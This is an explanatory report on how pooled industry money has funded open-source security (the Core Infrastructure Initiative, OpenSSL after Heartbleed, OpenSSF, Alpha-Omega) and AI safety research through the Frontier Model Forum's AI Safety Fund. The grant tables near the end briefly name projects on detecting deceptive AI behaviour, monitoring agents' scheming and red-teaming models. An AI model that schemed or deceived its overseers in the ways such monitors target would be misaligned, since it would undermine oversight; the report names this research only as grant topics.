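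Wheeler and Khakimov's software collected public data on each package, such as how popular it was, how many people contributed to it, how active they had been lately and how many vulnerabilities had been reported in it. A formula combined these data with an estimate of how exposed the package was to attack and gave it a risk index from 0 to 16. Wheeler and Khakimov then studied the most likely candidates and picked out those that worried them most. They did not examine the security of the code. A high score indicated that an important project might be short of people and should be looked at more closely.

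The Linux Foundation (2015) reported that the census had identified OpenSSL, OpenSSH, NTP and GnuPG, all of which the Initiative already funded. This confirms less than it seems to, because the Initiative had helped choose the packages in the census. OpenSSF notes in its summary of Wheeler and Khakimov's *Census I Whitepaper* (2015) that the riskiest packages also included xz-utils, which an attacker later targeted.

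The Initiative's other lasting product was a best-practices badge. A project earns it by meeting 66 criteria in areas such as testing, handling of bug reports and control over code changes. OpenSSL met 62% of them before Heartbleed and earned the badge in February 2016. By the time of van Someren's interview, more than 600 projects had signed up and more than 60 had qualified. A checklist costs little for each additional project, so it could reach many that would never get a grant. But it doesn't provide anyone to do the work, and a lone maintainer who has no time for bug reports won't have time to meet the criteria.

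### The dispute over network time

The Initiative's least successful grants went to network time projects. Harlan Stenn maintained the original NTP program, ntpd, at the small Network Time Foundation. Attackers had been using time servers to multiply the traffic they flooded their targets with, and in late 2014 the US National Science Foundation (NSF) gave seed money for a rescue plan.

According to NTPsec, the project that grew out of the plan, the first step was to move the code out of BitKeeper, a proprietary system, so that more people could examine it and contribute. Stenn's foundation declined to take part. The planners then forked the code, meaning they copied it and developed it separately. Raymond (2016), the fork's technical lead, writes in *A briefing on NTPsec* that the Linux Foundation took over the funding from the NSF.

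The Initiative also kept paying for the original time program. *NTF's NTP Project and Linux Foundation/CII Update* (Graves, 2016) reported that in May 2016 it renewed contracts for about 35 hours a month of Stenn's time and almost a day a week of Poul-Henning Kamp's. Kamp was writing another time program, Ntimed, so the Initiative was paying for work on three programs that did much the same job. Zemlin had said in the Linux Foundation's *Announcing Rapid Progress on Core Infrastructure Initiative* that the Initiative would probably fund competing projects, since open source is about "choice and the best technical solution winning".

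Each side thought the other was wasting the money. Susan Sons, a founder of NTPsec, said that ntpd's coding standards were out of date and that its patches came dangerously slowly. Stenn replied that his team had released five major patches in 2016 and kept old code so that people with old machines could still use ntpd. The journalist Byfield, in *NTPsec*, took Stenn's side and called the fork irresponsible, partly because Sons and Raymond had first got involved to help find money for NTP. Byfield said he could not judge the code, so his criticism of the founders' conduct does little to show which program deserved support. His stronger point is that the two projects now competed for donations that had not been enough for NTP alone.

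In November 2016 Stenn's team called its project "severely underfunded" in a statement quoted in *Time is running out for NTP* (Rashid, 2016). Google had been unable to sponsor the project that year, and the Initiative was paying for about a quarter of Stenn's weekly hours. In 2017 the Initiative did not renew its funding for either ntpd or NTPsec. Linux Pro Magazine speculated that the quarrel might have been the reason.

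Later that year, security reviewers compared ntpd and NTPsec with a third program, Chrony. In a statement quoted in LWN's *A security review of three NTP implementations*, the Initiative called Chrony "the clear winner" on security, and it considered Chrony good enough for most users. The article credited the Initiative with all three reviews, but Mozilla corrected this in a comment. Mozilla had paid for the reviews of ntpd and NTPsec, and the Initiative had paid only for Chrony's.

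A time program partly fits Varian's best-shot case, since most users need only one good one. The Initiative was therefore right to try several, but the comparison came after it had stopped paying for the two it had backed. In its defence, a great many machines already ran ntpd in 2014 and would have kept running it for years whichever program was best, so repairs to ntpd were useful anyway. NTPsec survived the loss of the Initiative's money. ARDC's *Grant* records that ARDC, a foundation with roots in amateur radio, awarded it $100,000 in January 2020.

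### OpenSSL before and after

James Walden, a computer scientist at Northern Kentucky University, made the most careful study of what changed at OpenSSL. He counted vulnerabilities, measured the code month by month and interviewed one developer. For the monthly measures he used a regression discontinuity design, which fits one straight line to the data before a cutoff date and another to the data after it:

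y = α + τD + β₁(t − c) + β₂D(t − c) + ε

Here y is the measure, t is the month and c is the cutoff. D is 0 before the cutoff and 1 from then on. The number τ is the jump at the cutoff, β₁ is the earlier trend, β₂ is the change in that trend, and ε is the error. If the earlier trend would have continued without the event, τ and β₂ together measure the event's effect.

Activity rose as soon as Heartbleed became public, so Walden set the cutoff for activity at April 2014 and used 50 months of data on each side. The code changed little until the team began a large clean-up in February 2015, so he used that month as the cutoff for the code, with 25 months of data on each side.

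| Measure | Level before cutoff | Level after cutoff |
|---|---|---|
| Changes to the code per month | 46 | 169 |
| Contributors per month | 7 | 21 |
| Program statements | 113,300 | 101,100 |
| Deepest nesting of code | 13 levels | 7 levels |
| Style inconsistency score | 57.0 | 4.1 |

Other measures also improved. The number of automated tests rose from 42 in the version current at the time of Heartbleed to 152 in the version current in 2019. Only 51 people had contributed code before Heartbleed, and 554 did in the 68 months after it, although 331 of them made only one change. Most of the gains in code quality were still present when Walden's data ended in 2019.

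People reported more vulnerabilities in OpenSSL after Heartbleed mainly because they had started looking for them. Reports averaged four a year before Heartbleed, about 30 a year from 2014 to 2016, and about seven a year from 2017 to 2019. Of the 91 vulnerabilities from the middle period, 86 were in code written before Heartbleed. Average severity, on a ten-point scale, fell from 5.6 before Heartbleed to 4.2 in the last period. Walden concludes that a low count may only mean that nobody is searching. A fund that chooses projects or judges its grants by counting known flaws could therefore be misled.

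Walden set out to measure the effect of Heartbleed, and the study cannot separate the effect of the Initiative's money from that of other help that followed the bug. The Initiative paid for two full-time developers, but other donations paid for two more. Rich Salz, the developer Walden interviewed, worked for Akamai, a company that delivers web content, and joined the project within months of the bug. Hundreds of outsiders sent in code. Google's free testing service, OSS-Fuzz, found nine of the sixteen vulnerabilities whose reports name a tool or technique. This other help might have come without the Initiative.

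Walden's study covers only OpenSSL. A comparison with similar libraries that got no grant would help, and Walden planned one with BoringSSL and GnuTLS. Walden first picked February 2015 as the cutoff by looking at the plots. Choosing a cutoff where a jump is already visible tends to exaggerate the jump, though the project's records confirm that the clean-up began then. The style score fell so sharply because the team reformatted all its code that month, which makes flaws easier to see but does not remove them.

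The order of events is the best evidence of the Initiative's own contribution. It paid for the OpenSSL team's first in-person meeting, in late 2014, where members drafted a release plan, a style guide and a security policy. They published the style guide in January 2015 and reformatted the code in February. The meeting and two paid developers plausibly led to this clean-up, which volunteers had put off for years. The audit seems to have mattered less. The Open Crypto Audit Project reported several possible flaws in 2016, but OpenSSL credited the audit team in only one of its vulnerability reports.

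Evidence from other projects is thin. *O$$ Security* (2024), from the Atlantic Council's DFRLab, compared the funding of popular open-source packages with automated scores for their security practices and found only moderate statistical evidence of a link. Its funding data came from sources such as GitHub sponsorships and Google Summer of Code, which mostly work differently from the salaries that the Initiative paid.

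### When the pledges ran out

The Initiative paid OpenSSL's two developers for three years. The project was "extremely grateful" but had always regarded the money as a "short-term interim measure" (OpenSSL, 2023). Its maintainers tried selling individual features and collecting sponsorships, but neither brought in steady enough income to hire people. Since 2020, most of the project's income has come from support contracts. By August 2023 it had just over 70 contracts, which paid for eight full-time consultants, more than the six that Marquess had asked for.

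Marquess had recommended such contracts in 2014. They work as what Olson called a selective incentive, because the customer gets prompt help, fixes for old versions or a FIPS certificate under its own name. The income also pays for work on the code that everyone uses. The Initiative may have made this business feasible by paying developers when the project had too few people to finish its existing contracts. But OpenSSL does not claim this, and contracts became its main source of income only three years after the grant ended.

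Paying customers can also steer a project toward their own needs. OpenSSL later split into a corporation for commercial customers and a foundation for individuals, academics and other open-source projects. A foundation employee explains in *Using Conway's Law for good* (2025) that small donations can now support work that has no commercial use and that a single organisation might have overlooked. OpenSSL has also continued to receive pooled money. In 2023, Alpha-Omega granted it $127,000 for security assessments that included eight engineer-weeks of code review.

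The fate of the Initiative is less clear. The first pledges would have run out in the spring of 2017, and the Linux Foundation named the backers in its announcements without saying which of them had renewed. It listed twenty in June 2015. The list it published with a later grant to Reproducible Builds left out only Adobe, but a company could stay on such a list without making a new pledge.

In 2017 van Someren called the Initiative "resource constrained", with more work than it could pay for. He thought that dozens or hundreds of widely used projects would struggle to respond to a serious flaw. At $1.8 million a year, the Initiative could have given thirty of them $60,000 each, the amount GnuPG received, with nothing left for OpenSSL, audits or tools. It kept working after the first pledges ended, paying for the Chrony review in 2017 and later publishing a preliminary second census with researchers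 at Harvard.

On 3 August 2020 the Linux Foundation launched OpenSSF, which took in the Initiative and GitHub's Open Source Security Coalition, according to Linux Foundation's *Technology and Enterprise Leaders Combine Efforts to Improve Open Source Security* (2020). Google and others had started a similar effort. Linux Foundation's *Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF)* (2021) says the groups merged because progress would be easier if they worked as one. By October, OpenSSF's *Open Source Security Foundation Announces Education Courses and Participation Initiatives* (2020) described the move of the Initiative's existing projects, including the census. The badge now carries OpenSSF's name.

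The documents therefore support two causes. The Initiative had too little money by 2017, and by 2020 its parent wanted to combine overlapping efforts. Other explanations are conjecture. Sponsors may have lost interest as the memory of Heartbleed faded, or the quarrel over NTP may have put some of them off. Google and GitHub may have started their own groups because the Initiative was weak, or their groups may have weakened it. The three-year term probably contributed too, because it required Zemlin to ask for the money again in a year without a bug like Heartbleed. In 2014 he had called three years a long commitment, "at least long term in technology scale".

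The merger did not immediately bring new money. A year later, the Linux Foundation (2021) reported that the pandemic had delayed OpenSSF's plan to raise money from membership dues. Meanwhile, grants from other sources paid for some of the old work to continue. Theo de Raadt, for example, was still receiving money through the Linux Foundation to improve OpenSSH, one of the first three projects the Initiative chose in 2014.

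## How much has OpenSSF raised, and what has it paid for?

In October 2021, fourteen months after OpenSSF was founded, 34 companies committed $10 million to it, its first large sum, according to the Linux Foundation's *Open Source Security Foundation Raises $10 Million in New Commitments* (2021). Later announcements added about $30 million in pledges for a ten-part plan, $7.5 million for the grant fund Alpha-Omega and, in March 2026, another $12.5 million. These sums total about $60 million, but OpenSSF has had much less than that to spend, because the pledges probably overlap with other gifts and did not arrive in full. Its published grants total between $15 million and a little over $20 million, and Alpha-Omega made nearly all of them.

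### A standing organisation

OpenSSF charges its members dues and runs a permanent organisation with its own staff, working groups and software, whereas the Core Infrastructure Initiative collected pledges and distributed them as grants. Half of the 34 companies, including Amazon, Google, Microsoft and JPMorgan Chase, joined as premier members and the rest as general members, a lower tier. The Linux Foundation did not announce what each company would pay or how many years the $10 million had to last. Google said its share was part of the $100 million it had promised the White House it would spend on open-source security foundations.

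By the end of 2025 OpenSSF had 117 members, ten working groups and more than 267 active contributors, according to OpenSSF's *2025 Annual Report* (2026). Its best-known tool is Sigstore, which lets developers sign a program so that users can check who released it and whether anyone has altered it. In January 2025, 5 or 6 million separate identities a month signed through Sigstore's public service, and by September the figure was 14 or 15 million. Another tool, Scorecard, automatically checks a project for signs of good security practice. About 60 projects held the Initiative's badge in 2017. By late 2022, more than 850 of the 5,000 projects taking part had earned it, according to OpenSSF's *2022 Annual Report* (2022).

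Other services attracted fewer users. In 2022, one working group offered office hours where maintainers could ask security experts questions, but only experts signed up for the first session. The group blamed short notice and too little publicity.

OpenSSF makes few grants from its own budget. Its Technical Advisory Council, which oversees the technical work, gave $100,000 to five proposals in 2024 and $663,248 to fourteen in 2025. The money paid for audits, technical writers, a mentorship scheme and development work on OpenSSF's own initiatives. The annual report's headline figures include $5.8 million for "14 critical open source projects", but OpenSSF (2026) later attributed that spending to Alpha-Omega. The reports for 2022 and 2025 have no chapter on finances, so outsiders can't work out how much of the dues goes to staff, events or tools.

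### The Mobilization Plan

OpenSSF made its most ambitious appeal for money after Log4Shell, a flaw in a widely used Java logging tool, became public in late 2021. The White House called a meeting in January 2022, and specialists from OpenSSF's community then spent about three weeks writing a plan with ten workstreams. OpenSSF and the Linux Foundation presented it in Washington on 12 May to US officials and more than 90 executives from 37 companies.

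OpenSSF's *The Open Source Software Security Mobilization Plan* put the cost at $68.4 million in the first year and $79.5 million in the second, give or take 50%. Most of this was for people, at $300,000 a year for each technical post. The largest item was code audits, at $11 million for 50 projects in the first year and $42 million for 200 projects in each later year, or a little over $200,000 per project. The totals left out a one-time $10 million push for digital signatures and the second-year cost of another workstream.

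Amazon, Ericsson, Google, Intel, Microsoft and VMware pledged more than $30 million at the launch (Linux Foundation, 2022), about a fifth of the plan's two-year cost. The foundation called the money an initial tranche. In an informal poll, OpenSSF's stakeholders said they already spent over $110 million on open-source security, and the foundation promised that the plan would add to this.

By early 2023, OpenSSF had raised far less than the $150 million its plan called for. In TechTarget's *OpenSSF GM talks funding, legal software supply chain issues* (2023), Brian Behlendorf, then OpenSSF's general manager, said the figure "was intended to describe true north" and compared the plan to an entrepreneur's first business plan. Instead of handing over $30 million in May 2022, the companies had told OpenSSF to develop its proposals and prove them first. Behlendorf had hoped cyber insurers would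 become a new source of money, but that was taking a long time. With the economy slowing, he wanted to make sure existing funding continued.

The only cash he mentioned was $7.5 million raised for Alpha-Omega in 2022. Google and Microsoft had put up $5 million of this in February, three months before the plan existed. Amazon Web Services (AWS) announced the other $2.5 million in December.

Behlendorf's explanation is consistent with the plan, whose authors expected to adjust their goals to whatever funding they found. It would therefore be unfair to call the plan a failure for not raising $150 million. The $30 million is a better test, because named companies had publicly promised it.

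Cybersecurity Dive reported in 2025 that these pledges covered services, infrastructure and personnel, so some of the $30 million may never have been meant as cash. Aeva Black, who ran the open-source security programme at CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, said the commitments had "not materialized at the amount promised", but gave no figures. David Nalley of AWS, who also gave none, replied that Amazon was investing more than it had just after Log4Shell, though some of its investments had not worked as well as hoped.

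Black blamed generative AI for much of the decline. Black said that after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, several companies that had made promises moved developers from open-source security to AI. Black had worked at Microsoft and saw its team "being picked apart". Microsoft did not dispute the account but said it remained deeply involved, and Google said it was still investing substantially. The shift to AI probably explains why some of the promised staff time never came, but it explains less about the cash, because the companies had made their money conditional on further proposals six months before ChatGPT appeared.

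The US government also applied less pressure over time. According to Black, CISA's advocacy had helped open-source specialists persuade their employers to keep their promises. After the change of administration in 2025, budget cuts and departures largely ended that work, although CISA said it was still focused on open-source security.

Readers can trace most of the ten workstreams through OpenSSF's annual reports and the *2023 Annual Report* (2024) and *2024 Annual Report* (2025) of its grant fund, Alpha-Omega.

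| Workstream | First-year budget | What followed | Result | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Security training | $4.5M | Nearly 20,000 enrolments in free courses in 2025; the wider education plan had no funding at the end of 2022 | Courses delivered | OpenSSF |
| Public risk dashboard for 10,000 components | $3.5M | Prototype in 2022; monthly importance scores for 500,000 projects by 2025 | Partly delivered | OpenSSF |
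| Digital signatures | $13M | Sigstore opened for general use in October 2022 | Tool delivered; share of projects using it not reported | OpenSSF |
| Rewriting code in memory-safe languages | $5.5M | $530,000 grant in 2023, with more support in 2024 | Reduced | Alpha-Omega |
| Emergency response team of 30 to 40 experts | $2.75M | No funding at the end of 2022; a similar corps was still a goal for 2025 | Not delivered on schedule | Alpha-Omega |
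| Scanning 10,000 components for flaws | $15M | In-house tools abandoned in October 2023; a contractor scanned over 9,000 packages in 2024 | Reduced | Alpha-Omega |
| Audits of 50, then 200 projects a year | $11M | Eight reviews finished or under way in 2022; more than 60 audits and other engagements in 2025 | Reduced | OpenSSF |
| Sharing data to find critical components | $1.85M | First list of 100 critical projects | Partly delivered | OpenSSF |
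| Ingredient lists for software | $3.2M | Paid work on one Python library from September 2022 | Reduced | OpenSSF |
| Safer package managers and build systems | $8.1M | $662,400 in grants in 2024; safer publishing at three registries in 2025 | Partly delivered, with less money | Alpha-Omega |

The workstreams that fared best already had an organisation or a product behind them. Developers were building Sigstore before the plan, and package registries, the sites from which programmers download libraries, had their own staff who could use a grant. The emergency response team still had to recruit dozens of experts, and it had made the least progress by the end of 2022. The plan had said that hiring might be the greatest risk to its timetable.

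Some of this progress would have happened without the plan. Sigstore and the training course both predate it, so their growth is weak evidence that the appeal worked. The plan also relied on projects adopting what it paid for. Nalley told Cybersecurity Dive that many of the packages AWS had tried to rewrite in memory-safe languages, which prevent a common class of bugs, "did not see [significant] adoption".

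### Google's unspent million

Google (2021) put $1 million into Secure Open Source, a Linux Foundation pilot programme that paid developers to make critical projects more secure. The public ledger on the Linux Foundation's *Secure Open Source (SOS)* page shows $154,940 spent and a balance of $571,060. The page lists Google's full $1 million and $4 from a private donor, but it gives the total donated as $725,990 and doesn't explain the difference of about $274,000.

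The most likely reason for the low spending is that the programme moved. In June 2022, eight months after the launch, Alpha-Omega announced that it was taking the programme over. Any later rewards would presumably have come from Alpha-Omega's budget and not appeared in the old ledger. But its itemised list of grants for 2023 includes no rewards for individual developers, so the scheme seems to have faded after the move.

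This may be because Alpha-Omega prefers to fund organisations that can hire people and manage their work, and came to see lack of time for security work as a bigger problem than lack of money. A reward doesn't much help a maintainer who has no time to earn it. It is unclear what happened to the remaining $571,060.

### How Alpha-Omega spends its money

Alpha-Omega was originally planned in two parts. Alpha would pay for security work at the most important projects, and Omega would scan at least 10,000 others for flaws. Google, Microsoft and AWS funded it in its first three years. In 2023 it became a directed fund with paying members, which gave it a more regular income and its own formal governance.

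| Year | Granted | Recipients | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | Just over $2 million | 5 organisations | OpenSSF |
| 2023 | $2.84 million | 8 organisations | Alpha-Omega |
| 2024 | $4.55 million | 15 organisations | Alpha-Omega |
| 2025 | $5.8 million | 14 projects | OpenSSF |

These figures add up to about $15 million, but the Linux Foundation (2026) put Alpha-Omega's total at over $20 million in March 2026. The larger figure may include grants for work that had not yet begun. The earlier totals don't match either. Alpha-Omega's reported total rose from $4.9 million at the end of 2023 to nearly $8.6 million a year later, an increase of about $3.7 million, but it counted $4.55 million in grants for 2024. Some money paid in late 2023 probably appears in the figures for both years, because Alpha-Omega had started to count grants in the year when recipients use the money rather than the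 year when it pays them.

Four people lead the fund. Three work for Microsoft, Google and AWS, and the fourth, Michael Winser, helped found it while at Google and now works independently. They reported that all their significant decisions up to the end of 2024 had been unanimous. They look for critical projects that could improve quickly with more money, and for organisations whose work affects many others. They don't try to rank the most important projects, because they see no useful way to decide whether, for example, Python matters more than Node.js, which runs JavaScript on servers.

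This method keeps the fund small because the grant recipients do the hiring. The sponsors' employees also help to run the fund, and Alpha-Omega said that over 91% of its sponsors' donations went to grant recipients in 2024. But the method favours projects that already have a foundation with managers and a payroll. Werner Koch, who maintained GnuPG almost alone, would have been harder for Alpha-Omega to fund than he was for the Core Infrastructure Initiative.

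The largest recipients in 2023 were the Linux kernel ($620,000) and the Eclipse Foundation ($600,000), which hosts over 400 projects. Prossimo, which replaces critical code with versions in memory-safe languages, received $530,000. The Rust Foundation, which supports one of those languages, received $460,000, and Node.js received $279,000. Homebrew, a package manager, received $175,000. The rest went to an audit of OpenSSL and to OpenRefactory, a company that scans code for bugs.

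In 2024 Alpha-Omega spent $2.86 million, or 63% of its grant money, on security staff inside open-source organisations. Package registries got 15%, audits and repairs 14%, and experiments 9%. The Initiative had also paid people at first, but it came to prefer tools and other work of lasting value. Alpha-Omega moved towards paying people, concluding that giving one trusted person responsibility for security does more lasting good than anything else it had paid for.

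The Python Software Foundation used its grant to employ Seth Larson full time. He audited the process for releasing new versions of Python and wrote guides that others used, including the Linux kernel project when it began to issue its own CVE numbers, the standard identifiers for publicly known flaws. The Rust Foundation's grant paid for two full-time engineers. Before that, three part-time volunteers could do little more than react to problems. The Apache Software Foundation has been building a safer system for releasing software, which six of its project committees were testing by the autumn of 2025, according to Alpha-Omega's *Quarterly Report Q3 2025* (2025).

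Salaries have to be paid every year, and Alpha-Omega wants its recipients to find other sources of money. By the end of 2023 the Rust and Eclipse foundations had added security to their annual budgets. Alpha-Omega set a modest target for 2025, that a third of its recipients would get security funding from at least one other organisation. It had expected self-sufficiency to take years, and warned that losing the people it paid for would do lasting damage.

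### Why Omega stalled

The attempt to protect thousands of smaller projects was much less successful. In 2022 Scovetta and Winser, two of Alpha-Omega's leaders, announced a toolchain that combined more than 20 programs for finding flaws. Alpha-Omega stopped developing it in October 2023 because it expected the work to bring a lower return over the next few years than its other grants. It also admitted that it was "not a software engineering organization".

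Alpha-Omega then relied on OpenRefactory, which analysed over 9,000 packages in 2024 and reported 75 bugs, 30 of them severe, or roughly one bug for every 120 packages. Alpha-Omega had also hoped to spread good security practice among these projects, but it learned that their maintainers, many of whom already worked nights and weekends, would be reluctant to take on more work. It concluded that "adding money isn't a quick fix".

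Its next experiment started with Apache Airflow, a large project that organises automated data processing and depends on more than 700 other projects. Airflow's maintainers picked 16 of these and contacted the people who ran them. According to the recipients' report, published by Alpha-Omega (2025), maintainers often ignore automated warnings but respond to personal contact. Some of the projects soon adopted safer ways of publishing their code. But this approach relies on people who know each other, so reaching 10,000 projects this way would cost far more than using a scanner.

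### New money from AI companies

In March 2026, the Linux Foundation announced $12.5 million from Anthropic, AWS, GitHub, Google, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and OpenAI, to be managed by Alpha-Omega and OpenSSF. This was more than Alpha-Omega had granted in its first three years combined. The money was mainly meant to help maintainers, who were overwhelmed by AI-assisted flaw reports, sort the reports and fix the flaws.

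The seven names represent five corporate groups, because Microsoft owns GitHub and Google's parent company owns DeepMind. AWS said it gave $2.5 million, a fifth of the total. The other companies did not give their amounts in the announcement, but AWS's figure is consistent with five equal shares. The Core Infrastructure Initiative had asked very different companies for equal amounts.

Several of these sponsors sell the kind of models that are causing the flood of reports. Stormy Peters of AWS came close to acknowledging this when she wrote about "the same advanced models creating these challenges". In the same announcement, Greg Kroah-Hartman, a Linux kernel maintainer, warned that grants alone would not solve the problem. He wanted OpenSSF's staff and projects to help sort the reports. OpenSSF agreed, and said the test would be whether maintainers could use AI to reduce risk and fix serious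 flaws faster.

Two months later Alpha-Omega began placing what it calls security engineers in residence. Open-source organisations contract the engineers with support from Alpha-Omega grants. The engineers check whether reported flaws are real, help write fixes and respond to emergencies, which covers some of the work planned for the Mobilization Plan's response team. The first engagements lasted six months, and Alpha-Omega has renewed the programme for another six. According to Alpha-Omega's *SEIRs* page, there are 26 engineers in 11 ecosystems, including Rust, Node.js, PHP, FreeBSD and the Linux kernel.

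At the Mobilization Plan's rate of $300,000 a year for each technical post, 26 engineers would cost $7.8 million a year. The March money would cover them for about 19 months if it paid for nothing else. This is a rough estimate, since the engineers may cost less or work part time.

Alpha-Omega projects that the engineers will validate, sort or repair about 7,300 findings in six months, or about 11 per engineer per week. It extrapolated the total from surveys that each covered two weeks, and it notes that nobody has audited the figure. The total also counts a false report dismissed in five minutes the same as a dangerous flaw that took a week to repair. Both kinds of work help overworked maintainers, but dismissing false reports doesn't make the software safer.

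One funded team, at the non-profit Open Source Technology Improvement Fund (OSTIF), has six researchers working through a backlog of about 450 reported issues. In the ecosystem around the programming language Erlang, new CVEs rose from one in January 2026 to 80 in August.

### Have flaws become rarer, or repairs faster?

OpenSSF and Alpha-Omega document many of the courses, audits, tools and salaries they have funded. Users benefit only if their software has fewer flaws or maintainers fix flaws sooner, and there is much less evidence on whether either has happened. Alpha-Omega conceded in its 2023 report that its measurement of impact was "still largely anecdotal".

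The best-documented results are fixes for specific flaws. In 2022, OSTIF's reviews, with money from OpenSSF and Google's security team, led to fixes for 22 vulnerabilities, nine of them serious. OpenSSF counted 52 fixed vulnerabilities in its 2025 figures. Alpha-Omega gave $137,500 for audits of FreeBSD, an operating system. The auditors found flaws that could let an attacker escape from a virtual machine (a simulated computer) and take control of the real one. FreeBSD's security team promptly began fixing them and published warnings. The fixes clearly benefit users who install the new versions, but many users don't. Nearly four years after Log4Shell, the flawed version still accounted for 13% of Log4j downloads, OpenSSF's Christopher Robinson told Cybersecurity Dive.

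Most of the evidence about how quickly funded projects handle vulnerabilities comes from the grant recipients. The Eclipse Foundation reported that in 2024 its projects resolved every vulnerability before making it public. This is a good result, but without figures for earlier years it isn't clear how much the grant helped. Node.js reported faster responses to security reports and more frequent security releases after Alpha-Omega began paying for an engineer, but the annual reports do not give the response times. Node.js could test the claim by publishing the median time from report to fix for each year since 2020, ideally alongside the same figures for a similar project without a grant.

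Preventive work is harder to judge. Homebrew now provides a signed record of origin for every package in its official index, and in 2025 three registries adopted "trusted publishing", which removes long-lived passwords from the systems that release software. In the same year attackers took over maintainers' accounts and put malicious code into packages that users downloaded billions of times a week. These attacks don't prove that the new safeguards failed, because adoption was still spreading. But the number of registries using a safeguard doesn't measure how many attacks it has stopped. Behlendorf had suggested tracking whether the average Scorecard result improved across a million projects. OpenSSF's headline figures for 2025 include the number of projects it scans, but not how their scores have changed.

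Counts of flaws can mislead, as they did at OpenSSL before Heartbleed. After its 2024 scans found few flaws, Alpha-Omega wrote that open-source projects were "remarkably secure". Two years later, funded engineers and volunteers were using much better tools on Drupal, which runs many websites. Drupal issued 256 security advisories from June to October 2026, more than in the previous two and a half years, according to Alpha-Omega. Most of those flaws had probably been there for years. Drupal's users are safer if they install the fixes, but attackers have AI tools too, and nobody knows how many flaws remain.

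## What has the Frontier Model Forum's AI Safety Fund paid for?

AI developers have pooled much less money for safety research than software companies have for open-source security. Since October 2023 the AI Safety Fund has made 23 grants worth about $9.2 million, less than Alpha-Omega granted in 2024 and 2025 combined. Most of the grants pay for ways to test whether AI models are dangerous. The best-known result is a virology test that several developers now use to assess new models.

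### Twelve million dollars from eight sponsors

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and four philanthropic partners committed "over $10 million in initial funding" to the fund, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *Announcing Chris Meserole as Executive Director and the New AI Safety Fund*. The philanthropic partners were the Patrick J. McGovern Foundation, the David and Lucile Packard Foundation, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn. The Forum now lists Schmidt Sciences, a philanthropic organisation, in Schmidt's place.

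Two years later, the Frontier Model Forum's *Annual Report FY 2024-2025* (2025) called the fund a $12 million initiative. This may be a more exact figure for the original commitment, or a sponsor may have added a little money.

The Forum has not published how much of the money came from companies and how much from philanthropists. The companies gave less than $3 million each on average, since that would be the average if they had paid for the whole fund. If philanthropists paid for most of it, the fund provides little evidence about whether rival AI companies will pool their own money.

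Earlier in 2023 the Forum's members had told the White House that they would help outsiders find and report vulnerabilities in their models, and the Forum described the fund as an important part of fulfilling that commitment. Sponsoring the fund also gave each company something it could cite as evidence that it was keeping its promise, which is a selective incentive in Olson's sense.

### From Meridian to the Forum

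The Meridian Institute, an outside non-profit, administered the fund at first. An advisory committee of independent experts, experts from AI companies and people with grant-making experience supported it, so the companies had a voice from the beginning.

Meridian began the first round in April 2024 by approaching researchers it had chosen, without an open competition. The Frontier Model Forum's *AI Safety Fund initiates first round of research grants* says the fund would pay only for research on models that companies had already deployed. Meridian promised to name the recipients that July. In August the Frontier Model Forum still described the first proposals as recently solicited, so the round seems to have moved more slowly than the April announcement implied.

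Meridian opened the second round to all researchers in late 2024. It asked for proposals on biosecurity, cybersecurity, AI agents (models that carry out tasks by themselves) and synthetic content (material generated by AI). A notice from the University of California, Santa Cruz (UCSC, 2024) gave 20 January as the deadline for biosecurity and cybersecurity proposals. DevelopmentAid, a grants directory, listed awards of $350,000 to $600,000.

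In June 2025, while applicants were waiting for the results, Meridian announced it was closing. According to a notice on the AI Safety Fund's website, the Forum would take over because of its "close connection to leading frontier AI developers" and its ability to direct research towards emerging priorities. The Forum awarded the grants that November and named the recipients on 11 December. It chose 11 projects from over 100 proposals, according to its *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees*. The Forum described the review as rigorous but did not say how much of it Meridian had completed.

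The Forum plans to spend the rest of the money on "narrowly-scoped research projects that target urgent bottlenecks". In August 2026, the December announcement was still the newest item on its page about the fund.

### Twenty-three grants

The Forum gives a total for each round but not the size of each grant.

| Round | Grants | Total | Average grant | Subjects | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
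| 2024 | 12 | $4 million | $333,000 | Biosafety tests, methods for addressing dangerous capabilities, detection of deceptive AI behaviour | Frontier Model Forum |
| 2025 | 11 | Just over $5.2 million | $473,000 | Biosecurity, cybersecurity, AI agents, synthetic content | Frontier Model Forum |

The two rounds leave about $2.8 million of the $12 million, before running costs. Meserole wrote in the annual report that the Forum and the fund had allocated more than $10 million, which is more than the two rounds combined. The difference might be administrative costs, or money the Forum had already set aside for further projects.

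These are the 2025 projects, with their titles put into plainer words:

| Recipient | Project | Field |
|---|---|---|
| California Institute of Technology | AI-driven detection of protein-based biological threats | Biology |
| Faculty AI | Automated probing of models for biosecurity risks | Biology |
| FutureHouse | Benchmarks for AI that designs experiments | Biology |
| Morgan State University | Performance of people doing cybersecurity work with and without AI tools | Cybersecurity |
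| Nemesys Insights | A benchmark and a human study, probably on industrial control systems | Cybersecurity |
| University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign | Cybersecurity risks of agents that operate computers | Cybersecurity |
| Apollo Research | Monitors that detect agents' scheming without looking inside the model | AI agents |
| Institute for Decentralized AI | Oversight of networks of many agents | AI agents |
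| SecureBio | Tests of agents on tasks that could enable large-scale harm | AI agents |
| University of Toronto | How sanctions regulate groups of AI models | AI agents |
| FAR.AI | The gap between models' safety and what attackers can do | General |

None of the titles mentions synthetic content, although the Forum lists it among the subjects of the round. At least seven of the eleven projects measure a risk or build a tool for measuring one. This fits the companies' 2023 announcement that the fund would mainly support evaluations and red teaming (probing a model for harmful behaviour). This focus leaves less money for research on making models safer once a test has found a problem.

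SecureBio and Nemesys had both received money from the fund before, and the Forum describes their earlier projects in more detail than any others.

### The Virology Capabilities Test

SecureBio, an organisation that works to prevent pandemics, used its first grant to develop the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT). The test measures how well an AI model can help a virologist whose experiment has gone wrong. Each question describes a laboratory problem, often with a photograph or microscope image, and asks what caused it or what to do next. Researchers usually learn to solve such problems from colleagues and their own failures rather than from textbooks.

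The same advice could help someone develop a vaccine or a weapon. SecureBio focused on methods with both uses and left out general laboratory techniques and a small amount of material it considered too hazardous. Everything in the test is standard practice in beneficial research, so a high score does not in itself measure how dangerous a model is.

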